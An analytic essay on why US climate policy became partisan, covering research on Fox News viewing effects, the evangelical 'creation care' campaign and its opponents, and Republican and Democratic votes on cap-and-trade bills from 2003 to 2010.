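Fox viewers doubt climate change more than other people do. WGBH's *How Fox News Is Helping to Destroy the Planet* (2019) cites survey data in which Republicans who watched Fox were more than twice as likely as other Republicans to deny that humans cause it. But people who already doubted climate change may have turned to Fox because they liked what they heard there. A single survey cannot show how much of the difference comes from that choice and how much from Fox persuading its viewers.

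Feldman and her colleagues tried to reduce the problem with a national survey of 2,164 people in autumn 2008. They compared people of similar age, education, party, religion and values, among other things. Heavier Fox viewers still accepted climate change less, and heavier viewers of CNN and MSNBC accepted it more.

This pattern appeared mostly among Republicans, whose views varied with the channel they watched, while Democrats' views hardly varied. One explanation is that Democrats had firmer opinions on the subject and could counter what they heard, which would make Republicans easier to persuade in either direction. The researchers also acknowledged that Republicans who often watched CNN may simply have been less conservative to begin with.

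A 2014 study that followed the same people over time gives somewhat better evidence. Jay Hmielowski and colleagues surveyed 2,497 Americans in 2008 and interviewed 1,036 of them again in 2011, as Popular Science's *Watching Fox News Increases Distrust In Climate Science* describes. People who watched Fox or listened to Limbaugh came to trust scientists less, and those with less trust became less certain that warming was happening. Other news sources had the opposite effect. If this is correct, a host could weaken belief in climate change by attacking the scientists who collected the evidence, without ever discussing the evidence itself.

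But Stecula (2017), in *News Media Diet and Climate Change Attitudes*, objects that Hmielowski's models did not control for party. This is a serious weakness, because Republican leaders were turning against climate policy during those same three years. A loyal Republican could have watched Fox but lost trust in climate scientists because of what party leaders said. Popular Science adds that conservatives' trust in science began falling before Fox existed.

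### Channel numbers

Economists have used Fox's channel number to study people who watched more Fox for reasons unrelated to their politics. Fox joined local cable systems in the late 1990s, and cable companies gave it a channel number largely according to which slots were free. Viewers tend to start at the low numbers and flip upwards, so more of them come across Fox at channel 25 than at channel 65. If the number is unrelated to local politics, any difference in opinion between places where Fox has a low number and places where it has a high one should come from the extra viewing.

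Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) developed this method to study voting. A typical difference in channel position (one standard deviation) led people to watch about 2.5 more minutes of Fox a week. The extra viewing raised the Republican share of the presidential vote among these voters by 0.3 percentage points.

Djourelova, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Media Slant and Public Policy Views*, applied the method to climate change. They first checked that Fox's channel numbers were unrelated to how Republican a county was in 1996, before Fox News arrived. They then used about 124,000 survey answers on a scale from 1 ("Climate change is not occurring") to 5 ("Immediate action is necessary"). One standard deviation more Fox viewing in a county lowered the average answer by 0.17 points, or about 4% of the scale's range. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.28 points.

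The effect is 13 times as large as the 0.013 points Djourelova and colleagues found by comparing counties with more and fewer Fox viewers. They suggest that people who watch Fox only because it has a convenient channel number have weaker opinions than its regular viewers and are easier to persuade. If so, the larger estimate does not apply to Fox's core audience. On the other hand, the study compared people with the same party and ideology, so it leaves out viewers who first became Republicans because of Fox and then adopted the party's view of the climate. MSNBC's channel number had an effect in the opposite direction, which suggests that both channels helped polarize viewers.

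In 2007, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared towns whose cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with towns that still lacked it. They estimated that Fox had raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by less than one percentage point. They did not study opinions about climate change.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

In September 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested what would happen if regular Fox viewers changed channels. The 763 participants typically watched about 14 hours of Fox a week (Fortune, 2022), and 92% were Republicans (Columbia Journalism Review). Broockman and Kalla randomly chose more than 300 of them and paid them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for a month, with regular quizzes to check that they were paying attention.

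The switch changed what these viewers believed about current events. They learned, for example, that the United States had far more COVID-19 infections than other countries, which Fox had rarely mentioned. Broockman and Kalla call this kind of omission *partisan coverage filtering*. Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight* explains it as networks choosing what to report based on whether it helps their side. But the viewers' attitudes to climate change, race and policing stayed largely the same.

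This result suggests that better television would not quickly reduce the partisan gap. It is weaker evidence that Fox had no influence on the gap, because a month of CNN might not undo years of Fox, and CNN spent much of that month on the pandemic and the election. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest change. With groups of about 300 and 460, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about 7 points, though statistical adjustments can narrow it.

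Filtering also explains Fox viewers' beliefs about the pandemic better than their beliefs about climate change. They may never have heard some of the facts about COVID-19 that CNN reported, but Fox had been discussing climate change for years, so they already knew what scientists claimed and had heard many reasons to reject it.

### How many people were watching?

Stecula argues that Fox's audience is too small for the channel to have polarized the country. Its prime-time programs drew nearly 2 million viewers a night, less than 1% of American adults. The evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC drew about 24 million and also carried plenty of cues from party leaders.

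A nightly average understates how many people Fox reaches, because different people watch on different nights. According to survey data cited by WGBH, 62% of Republicans watch Fox. Djourelova and colleagues cite research in which about 14% of Americans watched more than eight hours of partisan television a month. But many Fox viewers also watch CNN or MSNBC. In Stecula's October 2014 survey, 39% of people said they were at least somewhat likely to turn to Fox for news. Only 6% of people, and 14% of Republicans, said so and never watched CNN or MSNBC.

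These figures give a rough upper limit on how much Fox could have widened the partisan gap through the viewers who relied on it most. If it had persuaded every one of those Republicans to stop believing that the effects of warming had begun, the gap on that question would have grown by 14 points. In 2010 the gap was 41 points. The true effect through this group must be smaller, since some of them would have been sceptics anyway. Republicans who watched Fox along with other channels could add to the effect, but Stecula found that also watching CNN or MSNBC seemed to offset Fox's influence. Nearly half of regular Fox viewers said they were worried about climate change, according to the University of Cincinnati's *UC study* (2020).

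Fox could still have influenced people who never watched it through its effect on Republican politicians, though none of these studies measures this. About a quarter of the Republican-leaning group that watched only Fox called themselves extremely conservative, and most followed the news for at least an hour a day. Such people are more likely to vote in primaries, so Republican politicians had reason to care what they thought. If Fox made it risky for Republicans in Congress to support climate policy, those politicians' statements would have influenced voters who got their news elsewhere.

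### Origin or amplifier

Conservative broadcasters did not start the opposition to climate policy. In 1989, George H. W. Bush's officials were already resisting binding limits on emissions, and industry groups were calling the science uncertain. Gallup's polls showed a gap between the parties over climate change in late 1997, when Fox was only about a year old and missing from many cable systems. Limbaugh had been on national radio for more than nine years by then and may have contributed to the gap, but nobody has measured his effect separately from that of Republican leaders who were making similar arguments.

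Fox better explains why the gap grew, though its coverage does not fit the timing of that growth very well. Its programs were already stressing uncertainty between 1998 and 2004, yet Republicans' belief that the effects of warming had begun barely fell from 2001 to 2007. Most of the drop came between 2007 and 2010. Fox's coverage may have become more hostile in those years, as Sammon's email suggests, but the Republican Party also became more hostile. Years of sceptical television had probably made many viewers ready to agree when their party's leaders turned firmly against climate policy.

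Partisan media probably amplified a split that politicians and industry had begun, and its direct effect on viewers probably accounts for well under half of the gap among voters. Its effect on Republican politicians could have been larger, because they had to worry about losing a primary long before most of the public had made up its mind.

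## Evangelical Christians and the failed attempt at a conservative climate coalition, 2004 to 2010

Many Republicans who heard radio hosts mock climate policy were also churchgoers, and in the mid-2000s some well-known evangelical pastors began to say that climate change was a real danger. Evangelicals are Protestants who stress personal conversion and the authority of the Bible. White evangelicals were among the Republican Party's most loyal voters, so if their leaders asked for limits on emissions, Republican politicians could not easily dismiss the request as a Democratic one.

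### Creation care

*Creation care* is the belief that God made the natural world and that Christians have a duty to him to look after it. The idea had conservative roots. Francis Schaeffer, a theologian whom many conservative evangelicals admired, published *Pollution and the Death of Man* in 1970. In 2004 the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), an alliance of some 60 denominations, issued a paper on Christians' civic duties. It listed seven, including creation care (Cooperman 2007, *Evangelical Body Stays Course on Warming*).

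Climate campaigners liked the idea because it gave conservatives a reason of their own to act. Churchgoers could support limits on emissions because they believed God required it, and still dislike Al Gore. Psaros (2006) quotes Ted Haggard, then president of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE): "I am a white, heterosexual, conservative Republican evangelical, and I am an environmentalist."

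A poll from autumn 2005 made a conservative climate coalition look promising. Ellison Research found that about 750 of 1,000 evangelical or born-again Protestants supported goals such as reducing global warming or protecting wilderness, though only about 250 did so strongly. Among political conservatives, 44% would take steps against warming even at a high economic cost. But Christianity Today's *The New Climate Coalition* (2006) shows that, for the question on cost, Ellison told respondents to assume that warming was happening, that humans were the main cause and that it would threaten them in their lifetimes. Many conservatives disputed those points. The Evangelical Environmental Network, which wanted a climate law, had paid for the poll.

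### The Evangelical Climate Initiative

On February 8, 2006, the network launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative, a statement with 86 signers. They included the presidents of 39 evangelical colleges, according to Resilience's *Evangelical leaders join global warming initiative* (2006). Other signers included Rick Warren, a California pastor and bestselling author, and the U.S. heads of the Salvation Army and the aid agency World Vision.

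The statement claimed that people were changing the climate, that the poor would suffer most, that Christian morality demanded a response and that the need was urgent. It called for a federal law to reduce carbon dioxide emissions through a market-based method such as cap-and-trade. John McCain and the Democrat Joe Lieberman had sponsored such a bill, and the initiative's supporters had breakfast with Lieberman on launch day.

 

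Jim Ball, the minister who ran the network and organized the initiative, set out its demands at a Senate hearing in June 2007 (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *An Examination of the Views of Religious Organizations Regarding Global Warming*, 2011). He asked for a mandatory cut in emissions of about 80% from 2000 levels by 2050. By then 20 more leaders had signed the initiative and three had withdrawn.

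Ball tried to separate climate change from environmentalism. He called warming the major relief and development problem of the century and described a teenager in northwest Kenya whose nomadic tribe was struggling to keep its herds alive through a long drought. He also argued that pollution violates its victims' property rights, and that the government should use as little power as the task required. He vouched for the science by pointing out that an evangelical, John Houghton, had led the IPCC's scientific assessments until 2002.

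The initiative advertised on Fox News and Christian radio. Ball expected evangelicals' support to "shoot right up" once they were convinced that warming was happening.

### The case against

Other evangelicals had organized earlier. DW traces the Cornwall Alliance, a network that opposes climate regulation, to a declaration on environmental stewardship in 2000. In July 2006 the network, then called the Interfaith Stewardship Alliance, published a rebuttal signed by 113 evangelicals. One of them, Wellington Boone, had earlier signed Ball's statement. Baptist Press reports that Calvin Beisner, a seminary professor who helped write the rebuttal, said the two sides shared "the same basic theology" and the same motives.

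Beisner argued mainly that expensive energy would hurt the poor. He told Baptist News Global that poor people spend almost all their income on basics such as food, shelter and transport, and that higher energy prices make all of these more expensive. He also argued that poor countries need cheap power for clean water, sanitation and industry. The rebuttal concluded that it would be wiser to help people adapt to whatever warming came.

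At the Senate hearing, both sides used the same analysis from the Congressional Budget Office. James Tonkowich, who led the Institute on Religion and Democracy, a conservative Christian group, quoted the office's finding that a cap on emissions would take a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones. Ball cited its finding that the government could offset this by auctioning permits and returning the money to citizens. So the harm to poor Americans depended on how Congress wrote the law.

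The argument about poor countries is harder to settle. The Kyoto Protocol set no emissions limits for them, so their people would have felt the cost mainly through trade or later treaties. The rebuttal also assumed that warming would be moderate and that human emissions were probably a minor cause. If the IPCC was right that people had caused most of the recent warming, doing little would also hurt the poor.

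Some opponents argued from divine sovereignty, the belief that God governs the world. Christianity Today quotes a theologian at Phoenix Seminary who thought it very unlikely that God would have made an Earth that "good and necessary activities" could destroy. The Cornwall Alliance accepts that people can do some damage but considers the climate resilient and self-correcting because God designed it wisely. The damage to the ozone layer counts against this view, because refrigeration is also useful and the chemicals it relied on did serious harm.

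Russell Moore, a Southern Baptist theologian, made a more modest objection at the hearing. He said that the Bible tells Christians to care for the Earth but contains no blueprint for climate policy, and that tying scripture to a particular bill could trivialize the faith. He also said he supported most of the environmental laws Congress had passed since the 1970s. His denomination went further that month, when delegates to its annual meeting amended a resolution on global warming to delete a call for government research into cleaner fuels, although research would not have restricted anyone's energy use.

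Opponents also distrusted the environmental movement, partly because some of its members wanted to limit population growth, which many evangelicals associated with abortion. The Hewlett Foundation, which helped fund the initiative, also gave money to abortion-rights groups. According to Moore, Ball replied that any money the foundation spent on his campaign could not go to abortion. Moore accepted that the evangelical campaigners opposed abortion but questioned why such a foundation wanted to pay them.

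Finally, many conservative leaders thought climate change would distract Christians from abortion and marriage. Senator Jim Inhofe told the hearing that climate advocates had set out to "divide and conquer" evangelicals. The suspicion had some basis, since Democratic Party chairman Howard Dean had spoken of winning over young evangelicals with issues such as poverty and the environment.

### Richard Cizik

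Much of the conflict centred on Richard Cizik, the NAE's chief lobbyist in Washington. In January 2006 James Dobson, the founder of the influential ministry Focus on the Family, and 21 other leaders urged the NAE not to take an official position on climate change. Cizik had signed Ball's statement but withdrew his name to accommodate members who did not accept the science.

Cizik kept speaking about climate change, and on March 1, 2007, Dobson and 24 others asked the NAE to restrain him or encourage him to resign. Christianity Today's *Climate Change Is Here to Stay* (2007) quotes their complaint that he was shifting attention from "the great moral issues of our time". Christianity Today's *Dobson, Others Seek Ouster of NAE Vice President* (2007) notes that none of the 25 belonged to the NAE. The NAE's interim president, Leith Anderson, defended Cizik, and its board reaffirmed its commitment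 to creation care.

Cizik lost his job 21 months later over a different issue. In a radio interview on December 2, 2008, mostly about the environment, he said that his views on same-sex relationships were shifting and that he now supported civil unions. Christian Century's *Beleaguered voice of evangelicals resigns* (2009) reports that he also said he had voted for Barack Obama in the Virginia primary. He resigned the following week, after 28 years in the NAE's Washington office. Anderson told Christianity Today that Cizik's credibility as a spokesman was beyond repair (*NAE President Leith Anderson on Richard Cizik's Resignation*, 2008).

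Anderson had signed the Evangelical Climate Initiative, so he is unlikely to have wanted Cizik gone over climate change. The NAE's members disagreed about the climate, which gave Cizik some freedom to take a side, but he had much less freedom on marriage. Nobody can say whether the association would have forgiven the interview if he had made fewer enemies beforehand.

His opponents still treated the resignation as a lesson about climate politics. Christianity Today's *What Cizik’s Resignation Means for Creation Care* (2008) quotes Tony Perkins of the Family Research Council, who had signed the 2007 letter, warning against "walking through the green door of environmentalism". Any leader who breaks with his coalition on one issue gives his allies a reason to watch him on others, and religious leaders who speak about AI could face the same scrutiny if AI becomes a partisan issue.

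### Theology or party?

Ball's hopes depended on convincing evangelicals that warming was happening, but their belief in it fell during the initiative's first two years. In a 2006 Pew survey, 70% saw solid evidence that the Earth was warming, and 37% blamed human activity. In 2008, 58% saw solid evidence. The two surveys may not be strictly comparable, but the 12-point drop is close to the 13-point drop that Pew found among Republicans between January 2007 and 2008. Evangelicals' views seem to have shifted with those of the party most of them supported, even though prominent pastors were urging them to take warming seriously.

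Estimates of evangelical opinion also depend on who counts as an evangelical. ARPA Canada, a Christian political group that sides with the sceptics, cites a poll by the Barna Group in which 33% of evangelicals called global warming a major challenge, compared with 55% of other born-again Christians. The group accuses the initiative of defining evangelicals too broadly in order to claim wide support.

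Some researchers think theology matters in its own right, because people who expect Christ to return and end the present world may see less reason to act now to prevent damage decades away. Barker and Bearce (2013) tested this idea with a 2007 national survey in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*. HuffPost's *Climate Change Study* reports that 56% of Americans and 75% of Republicans in the survey believed in the Second Coming. After Barker and Bearce controlled for ideology, belief in biblical authority and other factors, these believers were about 12% less likely to agree strongly that the government should act.

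Nature World News (2013) says that the figure "increased by almost 20 percent" without the controls for party, ideology and distrust of the media. If this means that the figure rose to almost 20%, politics accounted for about two-fifths of the original link. If it means that the figure grew by almost a fifth, politics accounted for about a sixth. Some effect of belief remained either way. But the survey asked whether people believed in the Second Coming, not when they expected it, and someone who expects it in a thousand years has as much reason as anyone to protect the climate.

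*Divine Attribution*, a later study that used a 2012 survey, found that the effects of religious beliefs depended on people's secular beliefs about environmental problems, and concluded that earlier reports of religious effects were "not wrong, but overstated". Bjork-James (2020), in *Lifeboat Theology*, drew on long fieldwork among evangelicals in Colorado Springs and gave end-times belief more weight, because people who expect the world to end soon have little use for plans for its future.

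Belief in the end times does not rule out belief in climate change. *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism* cites a 2011 study in which 67% of white evangelicals saw recent natural disasters as evidence of the end times and 52% saw them as evidence of climate change, so at least 19% saw them as both.

Theology also cannot explain why evangelical leaders reached opposite conclusions about emissions, because they shared so much of it. Both camps accepted a duty to care for creation and the poor, which gave them a moral reason to act, but they disagreed about whether to trust climate scientists, environmentalists and government regulation. On those questions, the opponents agreed with most Republican leaders.

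## Votes that crossed party lines and the Republican reversal, 2003 to 2010

In 2006, evangelical campaigners asked for a climate law that already had a Republican sponsor. Senators John McCain, a Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, had brought a national cap-and-trade plan to a vote in 2003 and 2005. Each time, a few Republicans voted for it and a larger number of Democrats voted against it. Republican positions had changed by 2010. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013), a study of why cap-and-trade failed, cites a count in which 19 of the 20 serious Republican challengers for Senate seats that year called climate science inconclusive or wrong.

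### Four votes on a cap

| Vote | Democrats and allied independents | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCain-Lieberman, Senate, October 2003 | 37 for, 10 against | 6 for, 45 against | 43–55 |
| McCain-Lieberman, Senate, June 2005 | 32 for, 11 against | 6 for, 49 against | 38–60 |
| Lieberman-Warner, Senate, June 2008 (to end debate) | 41 for, 4 against | 7 for, 32 against | 48–36 |
| Waxman-Markey, House, June 2009 | 211 for, 44 against | 8 for, 168 against | 219–212 |

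The 2003 party figures come from the American Institute of Physics' *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003), and the 2009 figures come from ProPublica's *House Vote 477*. The 2005 figures are counts of the names in *McLieberman vote tallies, 6-05* (Ebell, 2005), an email from an opponent of the bill, and the 2008 figures are counts of the names in Grist's *An inhospitable climate*.

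Most Republicans opposed an emissions cap from the start. In 2003, 88% of the Republican senators who voted were against it, as were 95% of House Republicans in 2009. The reversal in Congress therefore involved the few Republicans who had been willing to cross party lines and the leaders who had tolerated them.

Support for the bill fell by five votes between 2003 and 2005, but no sitting Republican changed sides. Four Democrats who had voted yes in 2003, including Barbara Boxer of California, voted no in 2005. Ebell attributes this to incentives for nuclear power that the sponsors had added. Republicans who opposed the bill had replaced three other supporters. Two new Democrats, Barack Obama and Ken Salazar, had replaced Republicans who voted no in 2003, and both voted yes.

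More Republicans were willing to endorse limits in principle. An hour and a half after rejecting the bill in 2005, the Senate took up a resolution calling for mandatory, market-based limits on emissions. Jim Inhofe moved to kill it and lost, 44–53, with 12 Republicans voting against him. The League of Conservation Voters' *Global Warming* calls the vote a watershed. Ebell dismissed the resolution as "hot air" because it was nonbinding and required that the limits not significantly harm the economy. Senators could therefore support it and still oppose every bill that would impose limits.

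Republican support for a cap in the Senate peaked with the 2008 vote. The bill's lead Republican sponsor was John Warner of Virginia, who had voted against a cap in both 2003 and 2005. Four of the other six Republicans who voted with him had also opposed one before. McCain and Norm Coleman of Minnesota were absent but said they would have done the same, which brought the number of Republican supporters to nine. Of the Republicans who had supported a cap earlier, only Richard Lugar of Indiana voted no.

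But the June 2008 vote was on ending debate, so a yes vote did not necessarily mean support for the bill. Earlier, 32 Republicans had agreed to take up the bill, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 141*, but after four days of debate most of the party voted to block it. George W. Bush was still president and opposed a mandatory cap, so senators had little reason to expect a yes vote to produce a law.

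### Coal states and coastal districts

The Democrats who opposed the 2003 bill came mostly from states where a cap on emissions would have been expensive. They included Robert Byrd of West Virginia, both senators from Louisiana, both from North Dakota, and Carl Levin of Michigan, the home of the car industry. Four of the six Republican supporters came from New England. In 2008 Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat, said he was fully committed to cap-and-trade but could not accept a bill that might hurt his state.

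A state's economy did not determine how its senators voted, though. Jay Rockefeller, West Virginia's other Democratic senator, and Debbie Stabenow, Levin's Michigan colleague, each voted for the cap in both 2003 and 2005.

The House vote on Waxman-Markey followed a similar pattern. The elections website Swing State Project listed the members who crossed party lines and how much more Democratic or Republican each member's district voted than the country as a whole. Of the eight Republicans who voted yes, seven came from coastal states, including three from New Jersey, and four represented districts that leaned Democratic. Of the 44 Democrats who voted no, 36 represented districts that leaned Republican.

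The Democrats who opposed the bill included two of West Virginia's representatives and Dan Boren of Oklahoma, whose father had stopped the energy tax in 1993. Pete Visclosky of Indiana held a safe Democratic seat but feared for his district's steel jobs. A few Democrats thought the bill was too weak. Pete Stark, from a very liberal district in California, called it "watered-down".

These figures don't show whether such Democrats were protecting local industry or responding to conservative voters, because places with that industry are often conservative. In *Carbon Geography* (2013), Michael Cragg, Yuyu Zhou, Kevin Gurney and Matthew Kahn combined data on local emissions with votes in Congress. They found that poor, conservative areas emit more carbon dioxide per person than rich, liberal ones, and that their representatives were less likely to vote for limits. A national carbon price would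 therefore have cost the most per person in places that already leaned Republican.

The political scientist Matto Mildenberger explains in *Carbon Captured* (2020) why fossil fuel interests have influence in both parties. Companies that depend on fossil fuels usually have allies on the right, while the unions that represent their workers have allies on the left. Polluters therefore have allies in power whichever party governs. In the United States, Democrats could not pass a cap on emissions on their own as a result, even with large majorities.

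Regional interests explain why some Democrats dissented much better than they explain why nearly all Republicans voted together. In 2003, New Hampshire's two Republican senators voted on opposite sides even though they had the same regional interests to protect.

### McCain, the pledge and the recession

In May 2008 McCain, by then the presumptive Republican nominee for president, gave a speech on climate change at a wind-power company's training centre in Oregon. Jaffe quotes his warning that "time is short and the dangers are great". His campaign ran an advertisement that praised him for standing up to Bush on global warming.

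Skocpol thinks McCain had already begun to abandon the cause. As evidence she cites his League of Conservation Voters scores, which from 2007 to 2009 were even lower than those of Republican leaders. The 2007 and 2008 scores are poor evidence, because the League generally counts an absence as a vote against its position and McCain was often away campaigning. The 2009 score is stronger evidence, as is his choice of running mate in August 2008, Sarah Palin of Alaska, who doubted the science and wanted more oil drilling.

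Meanwhile, activists and donors were preparing to block a climate law. Americans for Prosperity, a group funded by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, drafted a "No Climate Tax" pledge. Signers promised to oppose any climate legislation that included "a net increase in government revenue". *How the GOP came to view climate change as fake science* (Anchorage Daily News, 2017) reports that Jim Jordan, a Republican representative from Ohio, became the first member of Congress to sign it, in July 2008.

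The pledge did not mention science, so a Republican who accepted that people were warming the planet could sign it. Its wording even allowed a carbon tax if the government cut other taxes by the same amount. But in practice it helped opponents define the whole subject as a tax increase, and a politician who had signed it could not easily bargain over permits later.

The financial crisis struck that September. Many environmentalists later told Skocpol that the recession had made a climate law impossible. She replies that during the same recession, the House passed Waxman-Markey and Congress passed an equally sweeping health care law.

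The public's concern had also begun to fall before the crisis. The sociologists Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined many polls into a quarterly index of Americans' concern about climate change. The index peaked in mid-2007 and declined through 2008. They found that statements and votes by party leaders had the largest effect on the index, while the economy had only a modest effect.

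Given their result, the recession probably did not start the decline, though it may still have helped opponents in Congress. A warning that a bill will destroy jobs is more frightening when unemployment is rising, even if voters worry about the climate as much as before.

### The bargain in the House

Obama took office in January 2009 and named climate legislation among his main goals. The US Climate Action Partnership, the alliance of companies and environmental groups, published its plan for a cap-and-trade law five days before the inauguration. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global warming* (2013), the alliance expected its business members to deliver the Republican votes that would make up for losing Democrats from fossil fuel states.

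The Republican leaders, John Boehner in the House and Mitch McConnell in the Senate, urged their members to refuse support for anything Obama proposed. Skocpol writes that they reasoned Republicans would get no credit if they helped and the country recovered, but could gain seats if they refused and it did not. They applied this strategy to every major bill, so it had little to do with the climate.

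Henry Waxman of California and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who wrote the House bill, therefore had to win over Democrats from districts that depended on coal and heavy industry. Their main tool was giving away permits, as Congress had done for acid rain. Obama had wanted to auction all the permits, but under Waxman-Markey the government would at first have given away about 85% of them, many to local electricity companies to hold down customers' bills. The cap remained strict. The League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy* gives the bill's targets as cuts of 17% from 2005 levels by 2020 and 83% by 2050.

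The bargaining produced a narrow majority on June 26, 2009. The bill would have failed if its eight Republican supporters had voted no. Talking Points Memo's *House climate bill passes barely* reports that once passage was certain, at least one Democrat got permission to switch from yes to no. The bill passed with 219 votes, one more than it needed, so no vulnerable member could be accused of casting the deciding vote.

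Giving away permits won the bill votes in Congress but did little to improve its reputation elsewhere. Conservatives still called it a tax on energy, and its complexity made that charge hard to answer.

### Protests, primaries and the Senate

 

The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, began in February 2009, after the television commentator Rick Santelli denounced the new administration's plan to help struggling mortgage holders. Its activists formed about 900 local groups. That August they confronted Democrats at public meetings over Waxman-Markey and health care. Unions, nurses and consumer groups eventually organized a response on health care, but climate campaigners held only a few events.

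In January 2010 Scott Brown, a Republican with Tea Party support, won a special election for a Senate seat in Massachusetts. Two days later the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that companies and unions could spend unlimited sums on election advertising if they did not coordinate with candidates. The ruling helped groups such as Americans for Prosperity in that year's campaigns, but it could not have caused 168 House Republicans to vote against Waxman-Markey seven months earlier.

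Lieberman made the last serious attempt at a Senate bill with John Kerry, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina. Graham withdrew in April 2010, complaining that Democrats planned to take up immigration first. Skocpol considers this complaint a pretext. McCain, who might have replaced him, was facing a primary challenge from J. D. Hayworth, a conservative radio host. In July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill, which had no declared Republican supporters.

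Bob Inglis became the best-known example of a Republican who lost his seat after breaking with his party on climate change. He represented a very conservative district in South Carolina and had voted against Waxman-Markey. But he accepted the science and proposed a carbon tax that would pay for a cut in payroll taxes, which the pledge's wording would have allowed. In June 2010 he lost his primary runoff to Trey Gowdy by about 71% to 29%. Inglis had also voted for the 2008 bank bailout and opposed sending more troops to Iraq, so his views on climate change were only one cause of his defeat.

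Five of the eight Republicans who voted for Waxman-Markey kept their House seats. John McHugh of New York left Congress to become secretary of the army, and the other two ran for the Senate in 2010. Mark Kirk of Illinois won his primary after promising to oppose cap-and-trade, while Mike Castle of Delaware lost his. Several of the eight represented moderate districts, so their results would not have reassured a Republican from a conservative district like Inglis's.

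Tim Phillips, the president of Americans for Prosperity, told the Anchorage Daily News that support for green energy disappeared from Republican advertisements after 2010, partly because candidates had seen what happened to colleagues. Phillips had an interest in making his group look powerful, but other politicians behaved as if he was right. Fred Upton of Michigan, who had called climate change a serious problem, removed references to it from his website during his successful campaign to chair the House energy committee.

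By election day 165 members and candidates had signed the pledge, and 83 of the 92 new members of Congress were signers. Republicans did well almost everywhere that year, so these figures don't show that signing won votes. Democrats on both sides of the Waxman-Markey vote lost their seats, including Rick Boucher of Virginia's coal country, who voted for it, and Chet Edwards of Texas and Earl Pomeroy of North Dakota, who voted against it. As in Oklahoma in 1994, Republicans won seats held by Democrats who had defended local industry, and regional opposition to climate policy became more Republican.

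### What the lobbying changed

Companies lobbied heavily on both sides of Waxman-Markey. Carbon Brief's *Lobbying against key US climate regulation cost society $60bn, study finds* puts the bill's share of all recorded lobbying spending at the time at about 14%. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in 2019 how much this lobbying had altered the bill's chances. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* outlines their method:

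1. In 2009 and 2010 people could bet on whether the United States would adopt cap-and-trade. The price of a bet gave a running estimate of the odds.
2. Meng and Rode checked whether each company's share price rose or fell as the odds improved. Suppose a company's shares fell by 0.5% whenever the odds rose by 10 percentage points. Going from no chance of a law to certainty would then cost it about 5% of its value.
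3. They compared these expected gains and losses with what each company spent on lobbying.
4. They used a game-theoretic model, in which companies on each side respond to what the others stand to do, to calculate the odds without any lobbying.

Lobbying reduced the Waxman–Markey bill's chances of becoming law from 55% to 42%, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. Meng and Rode estimated that this 13-point drop added $60 billion in expected climate damage, which implies that the law would have prevented about $460 billion of damage.

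Companies that expected to gain, such as General Electric, spent more than those that expected to lose, such as Marathon Oil and Ford, but the expected losers lobbied more effectively. Meng and Rode told reporters that their data could not show why (comments reprinted in Skeptical Science's *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*). One likely reason is that opponents had to succeed at only one veto point, while supporters had to get past them all.

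The estimate depends on the model and on how well the bettors judged the odds. Even if the estimate is right, the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing without any lobbying. The study also leaves out campaign advertising and two decades of work by think tanks, and it does not show whether the lobbying moved Republicans or coal-state Democrats.

### Skocpol and her critics

Skocpol blames the failure on a change in the Republican Party that the bill's supporters did not notice. In her account, conservative media and advocacy groups turned Republican voters against climate science from 2007, and the Tea Party then made compromise dangerous for Republican politicians. The US Climate Action Partnership kept bargaining with companies and senators who could no longer deliver votes. McCain had said after the 2003 defeat that supporters could win only "by marshaling public opinion" (Senate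 Commerce Committee, *Senate Casts Historic Vote on McCain-Lieberman Global Warming Bill*, 2003).

Environmentalists offered other explanations. Dan Lashof of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a member of the partnership, blamed Republican obstruction and Obama's weak leadership, and thought the bargaining should have included more businesses. Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund suggested that a sound plan can fail because it is poorly executed. The climate blogger Joe Romm argued that the bill had 51 votes in the Senate and that Obama could have used budget reconciliation to avoid needing 60.

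Skocpol, in *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, answers Romm by pointing out that more than two dozen Democratic senators voted in April 2009 to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation. Her reply is strong because those senators had closed off the easier route before the House voted. Her reply to complaints about Obama is also persuasive, since he helped round up the last votes in the House and it is hard to name a Republican senator he could have won over in 2010.

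Skocpol's proposed remedy is less convincing. She recommends that climate campaigners build a national network of unions and local groups, as the health care campaign had done. But Democrats could pass health care without Republicans, while the climate bill needed Republican votes to replace those of coal-state Democrats. If Republican politicians feared their own primary voters, as she argues, a network of unions and left-leaning community groups would have had little influence over them, though it might have won over some reluctant Democrats.

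### Voters, donors or legislators first?

Republican legislators moved away from Democrats on environmental policy in general well before Republican voters did. Skocpol calculates that the gap between the parties' average League of Conservation Voters scores grew from 29 points in 1990 to 63.5 in 2000. The gap between Republican and Democratic voters stayed at 10 to 15 points from the mid-1990s to 2006 on a long-running survey question about whether the country spent too little on the environment. The League exaggerates the gap between legislators by choosing divisive votes to score, but probably not enough to change the conclusion that legislators moved first.

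On climate change, too, Republican senators largely settled their position before Republican voters did. Nearly nine in ten Republican senators voted against a cap on emissions in 2003, when Republican voters were still divided about the science. In Gallup's polls, the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun fell most between March 2008 and March 2009. The oil industry already gave more to Republicans than to Democrats in 1990, so the dates cannot show whether legislators opposed a cap because of donors or attracted donors because they opposed it.

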